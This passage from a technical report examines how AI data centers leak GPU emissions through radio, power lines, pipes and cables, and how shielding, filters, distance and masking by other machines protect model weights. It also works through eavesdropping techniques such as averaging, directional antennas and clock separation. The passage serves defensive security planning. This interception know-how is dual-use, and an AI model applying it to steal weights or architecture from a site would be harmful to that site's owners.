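Man-made noise falls as frequency rises, and above some frequency the receiver's own noise exceeds it. For the receiver in Kuhn's example, with a noise figure of 10 dB, that frequency is about 260 MHz in a city, 115 MHz in a rural area and 67 MHz at a quiet site. An ITU guide on measuring noise lists man-made noise as relevant only up to 1 GHz.

Most GPU memory clocks run above these frequencies, so city noise does little to mask their emissions. The receiver's own noise is the limit there, and an eavesdropper can reduce it by buying a good amplifier, with a noise figure of 2 dB or less. At several gigahertz, replacing Kuhn's 10 dB noise figure with 2 dB would extend the free-space range by a factor of 2.5. At 100 MHz in a city, the same amplifier would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 0.3 dB, because outside noise dominates.

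### More land, less noise

A remote site usually gives its owner more land but less background noise to mask emissions. Below a few hundred megahertz, noise is about 10 dB lower in the country than in a city, which triples the free-space range at which emissions can be intercepted. For the same protection, the owner therefore needs to control three times the distance and roughly nine times the area.

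Most rural sites have room for a controlled distance long enough to offset their lower radio noise. If moving to one extends that distance from 30 m to 300 m, the longer path weakens the signal by another 20 dB, while the lower noise helps an eavesdropper by 10 dB, leaving the owner 10 dB better off. At the frequencies of GPU memory clocks, outside noise hardly matters, so the owner keeps nearly all of the 20 dB. Strangers with antennas are also easier to notice in a field than in a rented office across the street. An owner loses by moving if the new hall is close to a public road and the controlled strip around it is narrow.

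### What 60 dB and 100 dB of shielding mean

An owner without enough land can put a continuous metal enclosure around the equipment. Shielding of 60 dB leaves a thousandth of the field strength and a millionth of the power, so a free-space range of 1 km shrinks to 1 m. Shielding of 100 dB leaves a hundred-thousandth of the field strength and reduces the same range to 1 cm. The free-space formula doesn't strictly hold at that distance, but an eavesdropper would receive practically nothing even with an antenna against the wall.

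Kuhn's case for these two figures leaves out low-frequency magnetic fields, which matter more in a hall full of power converters than in an office. Metal absorbs less as the frequency falls, so the half-millimeter sheet that absorbs 860 dB at 1 GHz absorbs only about 27 dB at 1 MHz, although magnetic steel would absorb more.

The US benchmark for such enclosures is NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually called NSA 94-106. It replaced a 1964 version and covers installation and performance. According to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, in the engineering magazine In Compliance, it requires shielding against magnetic fields, electric fields, plane waves and microwaves, including 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. Meeting these requirements takes metal on all six sides, special doors, filters, and treatment of every pipe and cable that passes through.

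Buyers can easily confuse this with a weaker form of shielding, and a contract that specifies only "RF shielding" could produce either. The weaker form appears in ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold classified information, which includes drawings of walls with a layer of foil behind the drywall. The first In Compliance article found from the manufacturer's data that one such foil cannot provide 100 dB above 1.5 GHz. Many of the GPU signals that researchers have received are above that frequency.

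In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for a building that follows ICD 705, with additional protection against emanations, and for enclosures that meet NSA 94-106 around the racks that hold model weights. They leave open whether those racks need the full 100 dB of attenuation or a reduced specification. By Kuhn's reasoning, 70 dB might be enough for Class A equipment if the owner controls 30 m in every direction. The full 100 dB is easier to justify in a shared building, where an eavesdropper could be in the next aisle.

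### Cooling and size

A shielded rack has to let heat out without letting signals out. A rack drawing 100 kW needs about 5.5 cubic meters of air a second if the air warms by 15°C. Builders cover the vents with metal honeycomb, whose cells act as narrow waveguides. If a signal's frequency is too low to travel through a cell, the signal weakens by about 27 dB for each cell width of depth. Cells 5 mm wide and 25 mm deep would therefore weaken a 10 GHz signal by well over 100 dB, if the panel makes good contact with the rack all around its edge. Liquid cooling reduces the airflow needed but adds pipes that pass through the shield.

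Shielding a whole hall is harder than shielding a room. A US military guide specification published by the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) covers enclosures under 50 m² assembled from removable panels. A hall of 5,000 m² with a ceiling 8 m high has about 12,400 m² of floor, roof and wall. Covering it with panels of 1.2 by 2.4 m would create around 15 km of seams. Leaks also add up, so if a hundred vents each let through a signal 80 dB below the original, their combined power is only 60 dB below it.

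### Testing a shield and keeping it working

Testers measure shielding by comparing the signal received from one antenna by another with and without the wall between them. A 100 dB shield cuts the received power to a ten-billionth, so the tester needs a powerful transmitter, a sensitive receiver and care that nothing leaks around the wall or along the test cables. Testers should take most readings at doors, seams, vents and cable entries, since the middle of a metal panel will nearly always pass.

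NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011, revised 2022), a US military guide specification, provides for additional test points and a final test in service. The final test matters because an enclosure that passes when empty can fail after contractors run power, cooling and network lines through it.

Shields also degrade. The metal spring contacts around a door collect dirt and bend, bolted seams loosen or corrode, and a technician may drill a hole for one more cable. A fault that reduces the shielding from 100 dB to 60 dB multiplies the free-space range by a hundred without any visible sign. Data center staff replace hardware often, so their doors will probably wear faster than those of a cipher room. An owner who relies on the shield instead of surrounding land needs to retest it on a schedule and after every change to the enclosure.

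## Whether thousands of machines hide one another

The published experiments and the link equation both treat the target as the only machine that emits. In a hall, thousands of accelerators emit in the same bands at once, and a receiver outside picks up the sum of their signals. If that sum hid every individual machine, size alone would protect a large hall. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the machines are doing the same work and on how close the eavesdropper can get.

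### Where the idea comes from

Jaikaran and Benson list four methods that the US government has used against TEMPEST attacks: distance, shielding, filtering and masking. They describe masking as running many devices at once so that an eavesdropper has trouble picking out a single stream of data. But later in the memorandum, they name only the first three as methods used in designing rooms for classified work.

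The cited source for masking is the NSA's declassified history. It says that Bell Labs suggested masking, mostly for signals that travel through the air, alongside shielding and filtering during the Second World War. But when Bell's engineers modified a cipher machine, they relied on shielding and filtering.

Masking returned in the early 1950s, when a rule let sites run at least ten teletypewriters at once instead of controlling 200 feet of ground. NSA explained that "such a profusion of signals" would make interception and analysis difficult, but mentioned no test behind the number ten. If ten equal machines did unrelated work, each one's signal would be 9.5 dB below the other nine combined. An eavesdropper could make up that difference by averaging nine repetitions of a signal.

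Another experiment in the same history more closely resembles AI training. By 1955, engineers had modified teletypewriters so that all the relays operated together, producing one large spike per character instead of five small ones. The relays did not hide one another, because the size of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts could read it quickly.

In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), van Eck rejected the idea of protecting a terminal by filling the room with others. Experiments had shown that each terminal radiates most strongly at its own resonant frequencies, which differ even between two units of the same type. An eavesdropper could therefore tune to a frequency at which one terminal stood out. Van Eck did not report how many terminals the experiments involved.

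### When every machine does different work

Suppose that N identical accelerators run unrelated jobs and that the eavesdropper is far enough away for all of them to be about equally distant. Each delivers a power P to the antenna. As Kuhn explains, signals with random phases add in power, so the other machines together deliver (N − 1)·P. If outside noise is negligible, the signal-to-noise ratio for one accelerator is

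SNR = P / [(N − 1)·P] = 1 / (N − 1)

In decibels this is −10·log₁₀(N − 1), or −40 dB for 10,000 accelerators.

P cancels out of the ratio, so anything that strengthens the signals from all the machines equally leaves it unchanged. Moving from 300 m to 150 m, using a quieter receiver, or using a larger antenna that still picks up the whole hall does not help the eavesdropper. Kuhn also notes that widening the receiver's bandwidth helps less against other computers than against ordinary noise, because the other computers emit similar pulses.

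Outside noise matters at long range. The table shows results for an accelerator that would have an SNR of 0 dB at 30 m if it were alone, with the hall treated as a single point.

| Distance | Accelerator alone | Same accelerator among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 dB | −40 dB |
| 300 m | −20 dB | −40 dB |
| 3 km | −40 dB | −43 dB |
| 30 km | −60 dB | −60 dB |

The other machines reduce the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio by 40 dB at 30 m, 20 dB at 300 m and only 3 dB at 3 km, where their combined emissions have fallen to the level of the outside noise. A defender who subtracted 40 dB for masking at every distance would count some of the loss twice.

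N also includes only the machines that emit in the same band at the same time. Ten thousand accelerators do little to hide a storage server or a key-management server that emits at other frequencies. Even identical GPUs can emit at different frequencies when their loads differ. The core clock of the RTX 4090 that Horvath and colleagues tested ran at 2,565 MHz when the GPU processed 32 inputs together and at 2,865 MHz when it processed 128. They could still detect a slightly weaker signal at the lower frequency, so the separation was incomplete, but GPUs with different loads will probably mask each other less than the formula predicts.

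Van Eck's resonances cause a larger error. Suppose emission strength at a given frequency varies between accelerators with a standard deviation of 6 dB. The strongest of 10,000 would then be about 19 dB above the average power, and so only 21 dB below the rest combined. If every machine in the hall runs the model an eavesdropper wants, the eavesdropper can target whichever machine emits most strongly at each frequency.

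### When every machine does the same work

Training a large model usually involves many accelerators that hold copies of the model or of the same part of it. Each processes its own share of the data, then they exchange results, update the weights and start the next step together. They therefore begin each layer at nearly the same moment.

Their carriers still have random phases, so the powers add as before. But the workload now strengthens and weakens all the carriers at once. If m(t) is the variation that the workload imposes on one carrier, the total power at the antenna is roughly

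P_total(t) = N · P · [1 + m(t)]²

For the shared pattern, a hall of N machines acts like a single accelerator with N times the power. The gain over outside noise is 10·log₁₀ N dB, so 10,000 machines add 40 dB and multiply the free-space range by 100. ModelSpy worked at up to 6 m from one consumer card. If server accelerators leaked as strongly and ran in perfect sync, the same pattern from 10,000 of them would be detectable up to 600 m away.

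If the carriers also arrived in phase, the gain would be 20·log₁₀ N, or 80 dB. That is very unlikely, because the clocks would have to be locked to within a small fraction of a cycle, and the machines' distances from the antenna differ by many wavelengths.

The carriers' random phases also limit how quickly a receiver can detect a change in total power, however strong the signal is, because the total fluctuates even when the workload is steady. If the carriers cover 4 MHz, as the spread-spectrum memory clocks of some consumer GPUs do, a receiver has to average for about 2.5 milliseconds to detect a 1% change and about 25 microseconds to detect a 10% change.

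### What timing differences blur

Accelerators running in lockstep still differ slightly in timing. One starts a layer late because its data arrived late, and another runs slower because it is hot. If their start times have a standard deviation of σ, a feature that repeats f times a second loses about 171·(f·σ)² dB in the summed pattern. It falls to half its strength when σ is roughly a fifth of the feature's period.

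| Feature of the workload | Spread of 10 µs | Spread of 100 µs | Spread of 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step, every few seconds | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Pattern repeating 100 times a second | No loss | Under 0.1 dB | 1.7 dB |
| Pattern repeating 1,000 times a second | Under 0.1 dB | 1.7 dB | Lost |
| Pattern repeating 10,000 times a second | 1.7 dB | Lost | Lost |

Any plausible spread would leave the rhythm of training steps intact. It may blur the detail of kernels, the programs a GPU runs in sequence to carry out a layer, because they often last well under a millisecond. Layers fall between steps and kernels. After filtering, Xiao and colleagues kept 10,000 values a second from their recordings, and the part of ModelSpy that takes in the whole signal used only 500 a second. A spread of 10 µs would therefore barely affect a method like theirs, while a spread of 1 ms would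 remove much of the detail it uses.

The exchanges of results also limit how far apart in time the machines can drift. The fast ones have to wait for the slowest, so delays do not build up from one step to the next. An owner can find the spread in the timing logs that engineers already collect to speed up training. Engineers will usually want to reduce the spread because waiting leaves expensive machines idle, but reducing it also makes the shared pattern sharper.

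In pipeline parallelism, groups of accelerators hold different layers and work on them at the same time, so the hall does not share a single pattern. If 10,000 accelerators form 16 groups, each group of 625 gains 28 dB, instead of the 40 dB gained when all 10,000 share one pattern. The 16 patterns also overlap, which makes the order of the layers harder to read, though all the groups still follow the rhythm of the same training step.

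### Why the weights do not add up

When machines run in lockstep, only the parts of their signals that they have in common reinforce each other. Two accelerators with the same weights multiply them by different data, so the part of the signal that depends on the results differs between them and still acts as noise. The combined emissions can therefore reveal the timing of the model's layers while masking the numbers inside them.

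The parallel threads within a GPU are a possible exception, at a much smaller scale. Horvath and colleagues modeled these threads together, which let them predict work that had looked like noise and use it as signal. To do the same for a hall, an eavesdropper would have to know what data each of the 10,000 accelerators was processing at that moment, and someone with that much access could probably steal the weights in an easier way.

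Processing many requests together on one GPU also mixes their signals, but it does not remove the leak. In the far-field recordings, changing one weight measurably altered the signal when the GPU processed 32 or 128 inputs at once.

### An eavesdropper next to the wall

The figure of −40 dB for unrelated work assumes that every machine is equally far from the receiver. This is close to true at a distance. From 100 m outside a hall about 50 m deep, the nearest accelerator's signal is only about 2 dB stronger than the average one. The assumption fails for a receiver in the next room, or against an outside wall with racks behind it, because some machines are then much closer than others.

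A dense hall might hold 24 GPUs per square meter, or one 72-GPU rack for every 3 square meters of floor, including the aisles. This density is assumed and probably extreme. If the GPUs fill a half-circle with a radius of 50 m around the eavesdropper, with the nearest 2 m away, the hall holds about 94,000 of them. From far away, the emissions of each GPU are then about 50 dB weaker than the combined emissions of the rest.

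At the wall, the power from each GPU falls with the square of its distance r. A half-ring of width dr contains 24·π·r·dr GPUs, each delivering 1/r², in units where a GPU at 1 m delivers 1. Adding up the half-rings from 2 m to 50 m gives

24 · π · ln(50/2) ≈ 243

The nearest GPU delivers a power of 1/2², or 0.25. Its SNR is therefore 0.25/243, or about −30 dB, 20 dB better than from far away. To reach 0 dB by averaging, the eavesdropper would need about 1,000 aligned repetitions instead of 100,000.

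Distant GPUs contribute little to this total. About 3,600 GPUs stand within 10 m, and they supply half of the masking power. Doubling the radius of the hall would add 6 dB of masking against a distant eavesdropper but less than 1 dB against this one, so a bigger hall does little to protect its outermost racks.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every GPU emits equally in all directions, in the same band and all the time. Real GPUs differ, so the eavesdropper can look for one that is both near and loud.
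- Nothing stands between the GPUs and the eavesdropper. In practice, the front row of racks would block some of the signal from the rows behind, which reduces the masking.
- The walls and racks reflect nothing. Reflections inside a metal building would bring in more of the distant GPUs and increase the masking.
- The signal is in its far field. A voltage regulator's signal at 500 kHz is not, and its magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance. The same calculation then gives −19 dB, because nearly all the interference comes from GPUs within a few meters.

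Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, and −30 dB could easily be wrong by 10 dB. The difference between the two positions is more reliable. It suggests that an owner should leave some empty floor behind the outer wall, or put storage and offices there. With the nearest GPU 5 m away instead of 2 m, the same formula gives −36 dB.

### How an eavesdropper could separate the machines

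No two quartz clocks run at exactly the same frequency, and the difference can be enough to tell identical machines apart. *A Quantitative Approach to Eavesdrop Video Display Systems* (De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch, 2019) describes recording the emissions of three identical displays that showed different pictures. The displays emitted in the same bands, and their pictures overlapped at first. But the displays' pixel clocks, each near 65.3 MHz, differed by between 1 and 100 Hz. Averaging 50 frames in time with one display's clock made that display's picture clear and smeared out the other two.

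This was an easy case of masking, because each of three equal displays lies only 3 dB below the other two combined, and averaging 50 frames provides 17 dB of processing gain. With 10,000 equal machines, the same averaging would still leave each one 23 dB below the rest combined. If their clocks varied by up to 20 parts per million in either direction, 10,000 clocks near 65.3 MHz would also lie only about a quarter of a hertz apart on average. Separating neighboring frequencies would take recordings of around four seconds, and the clocks would have to stay steady for that long. De Meulemeester and colleagues had to keep correcting for drift as their displays warmed up.

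Accelerators have no such repeating frame, so an eavesdropper could separate two clock lines a quarter of a hertz apart and still be unable to separate the workload's effects on them. A workload that changes a thousand times a second spreads each signal at least a kilohertz to either side of its line, where it overlaps with thousands of others. Differences in clock frequency therefore help the eavesdropper most when changes are slow or signals repeat exactly.

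Antennas can separate machines by direction. At 5 GHz, a dish one meter across has a beam about 4 degrees wide, which covers roughly 7 m of the building's front from 100 m away. If the hall is 100 m wide, the dish excludes most of it and reduces the masking by about 11 dB. It can't exclude the machines behind the target. At 350 MHz, the antenna array that Kuhn describes has a beam around 30 degrees wide and would reduce the masking by only 2 or 3 dB. Reflections inside the hall would make both reductions smaller, because signals from everywhere in the building would reach the antenna through the same openings.

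An eavesdropper can also combine several antennas to cancel signals from unwanted directions, but can cancel fewer directions than there are antennas. This would work well against a few neighboring machines but poorly against thousands. De Meulemeester and colleagues gained 3 dB by adding a second antenna, but the noise they reduced differed between the two receivers. Interference from other machines reaches both antennas, so a second antenna helps against it only as far as the pair can distinguish directions.

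### Waiting for repetition or for quiet

Averaging reduces interference from other machines just as it reduces noise, as long as their work is unrelated to the target's. Averaging a thousand aligned repetitions of an inference raises the target's signal by 30 dB relative to the other machines', which would bring one accelerator among 10,000 from −40 dB to −10 dB. Ten thousand repetitions would bring it to 0 dB and, at a tenth of a second each, would take less than 17 minutes.

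Finding 10,000 repetitions of the same signal is the hard part. In normal service the inputs differ, the system sends requests to different machines, and each machine handles several requests together. The eavesdropper also cannot use the signal itself to align the recordings when the signal is 40 dB below everything else. An eavesdropper who is also a customer would have an advantage, because they could send the same request repeatedly and would know roughly when it ran. Operators can make this harder by varying which machine handles a request and which other requests run alongside it.

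Recovering a model's weights already takes many recordings, and masking by neighboring machines increases that number. Horvath and colleagues needed two million recordings from 1 m away. If neighboring machines had raised the noise by 30 dB, they would have needed two billion, which would take 15 months to collect at 50 a second.

Masking is weakest when few machines are running. A hall being filled may have only one row of racks in use for weeks, and a hall under repair may have most of its racks switched off. If only ten accelerators are working, the emissions from each are 9.5 dB below those of the other nine combined, as in the teletypewriter rule. An eavesdropper with a hidden recorder can wait months for these conditions.

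Lockstep training may produce short quiet periods at every step, when the fast accelerators have finished and a slow one is among the few still calculating. If waiting accelerators emit much less than busy ones, the slow one's signal could stand out for a few milliseconds, thousands of times a day. This is speculative, since waiting GPUs often keep checking for new data and may emit nearly as much as busy ones.

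Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues observe that a noisy system can still leak if a receiver can isolate a coherent component, a part of the signal that keeps a steady relationship to a clock or an event. The total amount of noise in a hall is a poor guide to security unless the noise has the same frequency, direction and timing as the signal carrying the secret.

### No published test with many GPUs

Xiao and colleagues left separating the signals of several GPUs to future work, and later research doesn't appear to have tested it. For example, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers recovering a language model's output and its users' prompts from electromagnetic leakage, but on edge devices, which are small computers outside data centers.

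The closest published tests used two identical graphics cards, which the website researchers told apart from 3 m away, and the three displays. Researchers overcame 0 dB and 3 dB of masking in these tests, respectively, whereas a hall of 10,000 machines might provide 40 dB. No larger test has been published, so it is not known whether masking works in a hall.

A site owner is well placed to run the missing test. They could run an alternating workload on one accelerator and measure its sidebands from outside the building while neighboring machines start up. If the jobs are unrelated, the noise around the sidebands should rise by about 10 dB for each tenfold increase in the number of neighbors, once the neighbors' emissions exceed the outside noise. Running the alternating workload in lockstep on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 machines should raise the sidebands themselves by 10 dB at each step. Any shortfall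 would show how much timing differences between the machines blur the pattern.

### Masking on purpose

Owners could also mask emissions deliberately. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy inferences on the same GPU as the real one. A dummy signal of equal strength only brings the SNR down to 0 dB, but it comes from the same chip and the same clock, so neither an antenna nor a frequency difference can separate the two. The dummy job also slows the real one. If it takes half of the GPU's time, the owner needs twice as many GPUs to do the same work.

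Jamming with a radio transmitter is less attractive. The GPU signals that Xiao and colleagues received covered 5 to 6 GHz, and a jammer across that range would disrupt Wi-Fi. Van Eck considered adding noise the worst kind of solution in terms of radio interference, because manufacturers already struggled to meet the limits. An eavesdropper can also average out random noise. De Meulemeester and colleagues discuss a jammer synchronized with the signal it protects, which resists averaging. But they point out that it would have to cover every stage of the equipment that leaks at a different rate.

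For lockstep training, an operator could stagger the start times of groups of machines by a few milliseconds. This would blur the layers in the combined signal without adding noise, though the groups would have to wait for each other at every exchange. A 5 ms delay in a 5-second step lengthens training by 0.1%, which may cost little compared with shielding. Staggering would not hide the training step itself, and nobody seems to have tested it as a defense.

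### Which secrets masking protects

How much protection an owner gets depends on the secret and on the kind of work in the hall.

| Secret | Unrelated jobs | Lockstep training |
|---|---|---|
| When the hall is busy or a large job starts | Little protection | None, and the range increases |
| Architecture | Good from a distance, weaker at the wall | Poor for layers that last much longer than the timing spread |
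| Cryptographic keys | Depends on how many similar machines are active | Depends on how many similar machines are active |
| Weights | Strong | Strong |

Unrelated jobs hide small changes in activity better than large ones. A job on 100 of 10,000 accelerators changes the total power by at most about 1%, whereas a job that fills the hall changes nearly all of it. Thousands of accelerators serving the same model, each with its own timing, also do not hide their shared average behavior, because the spectrum of their combined signal has roughly the shape of one machine's spectrum. With enough recording time, an eavesdropper might learn how fast the model typically produces tokens, though probably not the order of its layers.

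Masking is least certain for cryptographic keys. An ordinary processor or a dedicated security chip often handles them, and a hall may contain only a few of those. Thousands of GPUs then mask the keys only where their emissions overlap with those of the chip handling the keys.

Machines doing unrelated work add their power to the outside noise in the link equation's noise term. A cautious defender would calculate that power for the closest place an eavesdropper could stand and the smallest number of machines that will be running. When N machines share the pattern being intercepted, they instead raise the signal term by 10·log₁₀ N dB minus the loss from timing differences. A single allowance for masking would therefore have the wrong sign for some of the secrets in the hall. An owner who cannot guarantee that unrelated work will always be running nearby should set the masking allowance to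 zero.

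## Signals that leave on power lines, pipes and cables

A radio signal weakens with every meter of air, so a site owner can draw a circle around the hall at the interception range. A signal on a wire has no such circle. In the 2003 technical report, Kuhn gives a separate link equation for conducted signals, and it contains no term for distance:

SNR = (U · G_p) / (a_c · U_n · f_r)

U is the signal's voltage where it leaves the equipment, a_c is the loss along the conductor and U_n is the noise voltage at the receiver. Processing gain and receiver noise enter the calculation as they do for radio signals. Objects on the line, such as circuit panels, transformers and filters, cause most of a_c, and the line's length adds little. The main things to establish for each conductor are therefore where it leaves the controlled area and which of these objects are on it before that point.

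The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) puts any site with more than 100 m of inspectable space in its least restrictive category. But it normally waives the separation rules for an ordinary copper signal line that runs close to sensitive equipment only if more than 2,000 m of the line lies inside that space. The required length is 1,000 m if the signal would first have to pass through another piece of equipment, and 250 m if it would first have to pass through a pipe or duct.

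Under the manual, a power line normally needs no filter if it leaves the inspectable space only after joining a part of the supply that runs at 10,000 volts or more and carries an average load above 100,000 volt-amperes. This is presumably because a load that large comes from many users, whose signals mix on the line. A single AI rack can now draw 100 kW, so a training hall far exceeds the load threshold even if all its machines are running the same secret job.

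### From the chip to the grid

Capacitors on the chip, its package and the board supply the fastest changes in current, which keeps most of the core clock's signal off the power wiring. The voltage regulator passes on slower changes and adds its own switching signal at a few hundred kilohertz. The busbar filters out almost none of this and combines the currents of every board in the rack.

The rack's power supply removes much more of the signal. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) explains that the supply holds its input current for one or two mains cycles, so a facility's load takes roughly 50 milliseconds to rise or fall. Slower changes pass through. The supply also adds switching noise, and some high-frequency signals bypass it through stray capacitance between its input and output.

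How well an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) blocks signals depends on its type and setting. A double-conversion UPS turns the incoming alternating current into direct current and back again, which should block most fast signals. In the energy-saving "eco" mode, the current bypasses both conversions, and the grid is connected directly to the servers' power supplies. An owner who relies on the UPS as a filter could lose that protection if someone switches it to eco mode. According to the U.S. Air Force manual, most small UPS units do little to weaken compromising emanations, and a few amplify them.

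Transformers pass slow changes in load in full. High-frequency signals can cross an ordinary transformer through the capacitance between its windings. According to the manual, isolation transformers with three internal metal shields block these signals well, unless the designer has connected the ground and neutral conductors on both sides.

| Rate of change | What it reflects | What happens on the power path |
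|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MHz | Core and memory clocks | Capacitors remove most of it; cables radiate some of the rest |
| 100 kHz to 1 MHz | Switching of regulators and supplies | Filters can remove it |
| 100 Hz to 10 kHz | Layers and kernels | Power supplies smooth it; filters may remove only part |
| 5 to 30 Hz | Fluctuations within a training step | Some of it passes |
| 0.1 to 3 Hz | Training steps | All of it passes unless the site stores energy or evens out the load |
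| Minutes to months | Start, end and size of a job | All of it passes |

### Loss and noise on a power line

Data on how power lines carry high-frequency signals are sparse. Kuhn relies on a small study of three suburban houses and one apartment in and around New York City, covering 1 to 60 MHz. The loss between two outlets averaged about 10 dB on the same circuit and 40 dB on different circuits. The loss varied with frequency by as much as 60 dB, because signals reflect from the open ends of the wiring and cancel at some frequencies. With no appliances running nearby, the noise was about 40 dB above the thermal level from 1 to 20 MHz and 25 to 30 dB above it from 20 to 60 MHz.

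The international interference standard limits conducted emissions only between 150 kHz and 30 MHz. For Class B equipment, the limit on power cables from 0.5 to 5 MHz is 56 dBµV (decibels relative to one microvolt) in a 9 kHz band. Suppose a regulator's harmonic at 2 MHz just meets this limit. Noise 40 dB above the thermal level is about 12 dBµV in that band, so the harmonic's SNR is 34 dB at another outlet on the same circuit and 4 dB on a different circuit. If the workload changes the harmonic's strength by 1%, the part that carries information is 40 dB weaker, so its SNR is −6 dB on the same circuit and −36 dB on the different one. An eavesdropper would need about four aligned repetitions on the same circuit and about 4,000 on the different one.

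These are household figures, and a data center's thick feeders and heavy switching noise will give different ones. The gap between the circuits is still a reason for caution in shared buildings, where another tenant's rack may be on the same circuit as the target.

Kuhn concluded that conducted emissions must be about 57 dB below the interference limit on power cables and 71 dB below it on communications cables, and suggested 70 dB of suppression. The 57 dB figure seems to include a 32 dB bandwidth correction meant for the 120 kHz band of the radiated limit. The conducted limit uses a 9 kHz band, for which the same rule gives a correction of 55 dB. Emissions on power cables would then have to be about 80 dB below the limit.

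### What power-line filters stop

A power-line filter passes the mains frequency and blocks everything well above it. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023) describes filters made by MPE, where Currie is a director. Their passband for mains power is 0 to 50 Hz. The benchmark is 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz for a building's supply and 60 dB from 100 kHz to 1 GHz for individual equipment. Only the building filter would close an 80 dB gap. Ordinary commercial filters, designed for frequencies up to about 30 MHz, stop working properly at the gigahertz frequencies of GPU memory clocks.

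A filter that removes a regulator's 500 kHz carrier also removes any information modulated onto it, even if that information changes slowly. The same slow changes can still leave as changes in total load, at frequencies the filter has to pass.

MPE's largest filter carries 4,800 amperes. At 480 volts on three phases, that is about 4 MW, so a 100 MW site would need at least 25. The U.S. Air Force manual recommends a filter on each piece of equipment, partly because large currents can saturate a filter's magnetic cores and make it less effective. A hall would then need thousands of filters, each taking up space and giving off heat.

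Installed filters often perform much worse than specified. A cable that runs past the filter can pick up the signal on the far side, so builders mount filters in the wall of a shielded enclosure. Two filters in series can also interact and block less than expected. Owners should therefore measure the attenuation after installation, with the hall under load.

### Ground conductors

Many filters divert the unwanted signal to ground, so they can move the leak from the power line to the ground conductor. According to the manual, a filter with an inductor at its input puts much less signal onto the ground than one with a capacitor there.

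Kuhn recounts that field telephones in the First World War used a single wire and returned the current through the earth. The German army picked up enemy conversations from the small voltages this produced between metal spikes in the soil. The French and British responded by moving their earth connections hundreds and later thousands of meters behind the front and by using twisted pairs of wires.

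Ground conductors protect people from electric shock, so an owner cannot just cut them. Owners usually bond racks, pipes and structural metal together at many points, so that most of the current returns to its source by a short path inside the building. Isolation transformers also help by breaking the loops that would otherwise carry ground currents to other parts of the site.

### Cooling pipes and ducts

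Pipes, air ducts, sprinkler lines and metal wall studs can pick up signals from nearby equipment. Liquid cooling makes this more of a concern in an AI hall, because coolant lines run to the accelerators and often connect to metal pipes that lead to cooling equipment outdoors.

The standard remedy for a metal pipe that carries signals is to replace a short section with plastic where the pipe leaves the inspectable space. If the break is too close to the equipment, the pipe beyond it can pick up the signal again. A hollow pipe can also act as a waveguide and beam a high-frequency signal across the gap, so the U.S. Air Force manual recommends offsetting the two ends.

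Water in a pipe absorbs tens of decibels per meter at 1 GHz and far more at 5 GHz, so dry sprinkler pipes and air ducts are more likely to act as waveguides. But water also conducts electricity. A one-meter plastic section in a pipe 20 cm across, filled with tap water, has a resistance of only several hundred ohms, so it weakens a signal on the pipe without fully isolating it.

### Control cables and armored fiber

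Halls also contain copper cables for fire alarms, door locks, temperature sensors and telephones. These cables are not meant to carry secret information, but they often run past the racks and on to a gatehouse or a neighboring building.

Encrypting the traffic on a line does not protect against this kind of leak. Kuhn retells a story from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former MI5 scientist. In 1960, British intelligence was trying to learn France's negotiating position but could not break the French diplomatic cipher, so it tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London. The enciphered traffic carried a faint second signal, which turned out to be the original text leaking through the cipher machine.

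Optical fiber neither picks up nor conducts radio signals, so replacing the last copper lines across the boundary with fiber removes this path. But many fiber cables contain steel armor or metal strength members, which conduct like a pipe. Where installers can't avoid this metal, the manual calls for grounding it at both ends. An all-plastic cable is the simpler choice for a crossing. The manual also tells installers to remove old cables left in the ceiling, or to bundle and ground them.

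### How a conductor radiates again outside the shield

A conductor that picks up a signal inside a shielded enclosure can carry it through the wall and radiate it outside. A current of only about 5 microamperes at 100 MHz, on a straight wire 1.5 m long, produces a field of roughly 30 dBµV/m at 10 m, which is the Class B limit for radiated emissions. One unfiltered alarm cable could therefore undo most of the benefit of a 100 dB enclosure.

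This is also why the limits on conducted emissions end at 30 MHz. Above that frequency, the main effect is radiation from the cables, which the test for radiated emissions measures.

If a cable carries emissions 200 m from the hall to a gatehouse at the fence and re-radiates them there, the owner has to measure the radiated range from the gatehouse as well as from the hall. The signal will be weaker there than at the racks, but an eavesdropper may be only a few meters away. The remedy is to filter or break every conductor where it leaves the shield or the building.

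### Power swings during training

Filters cannot stop changes in total load, and training produces very large ones. All the accelerators repeatedly calculate at close to full power, then drop towards idle power while they exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a large training job on racks of Nvidia H100 GPUs. The power varied mainly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The paper puts the swings of the largest jobs at tens or hundreds of megawatts and reports further dips when a job pauses to save its progress.

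*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) shows how the power swing grows with the number of GPUs in a training job. An H100 draws 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle. With 90% efficient power supplies, the swing is 667 watts per GPU, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 GPUs. The training steps that cause these swings last 1 to 10 seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a faster oscillation, at 5 to 30 Hz, within the high-power part of each step.

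People outside data centers have already seen these rhythms. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the Virginia utility Dominion found a regular cycle of about 0.40 Hz in a year of recordings from its grid. Engineers first thought it was a stability problem and later traced it to data center workloads. If each cycle was one training step, each step took about 2.5 seconds.

Dominion had its own instruments on the grid, but others may not need such good access. Nvidia warns that sudden changes in a data center's load can cause spikes or sags in other customers' supply voltage. On a connection with a short-circuit strength of 5,000 MVA, a 50 MW swing would change the voltage by at most 1% and more likely by about 0.1%. A good recorder could probably follow even this small change because it repeats every few seconds. The utility's stored measurements are another weak point because the site owner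 has no control over them.

### What the swings reveal

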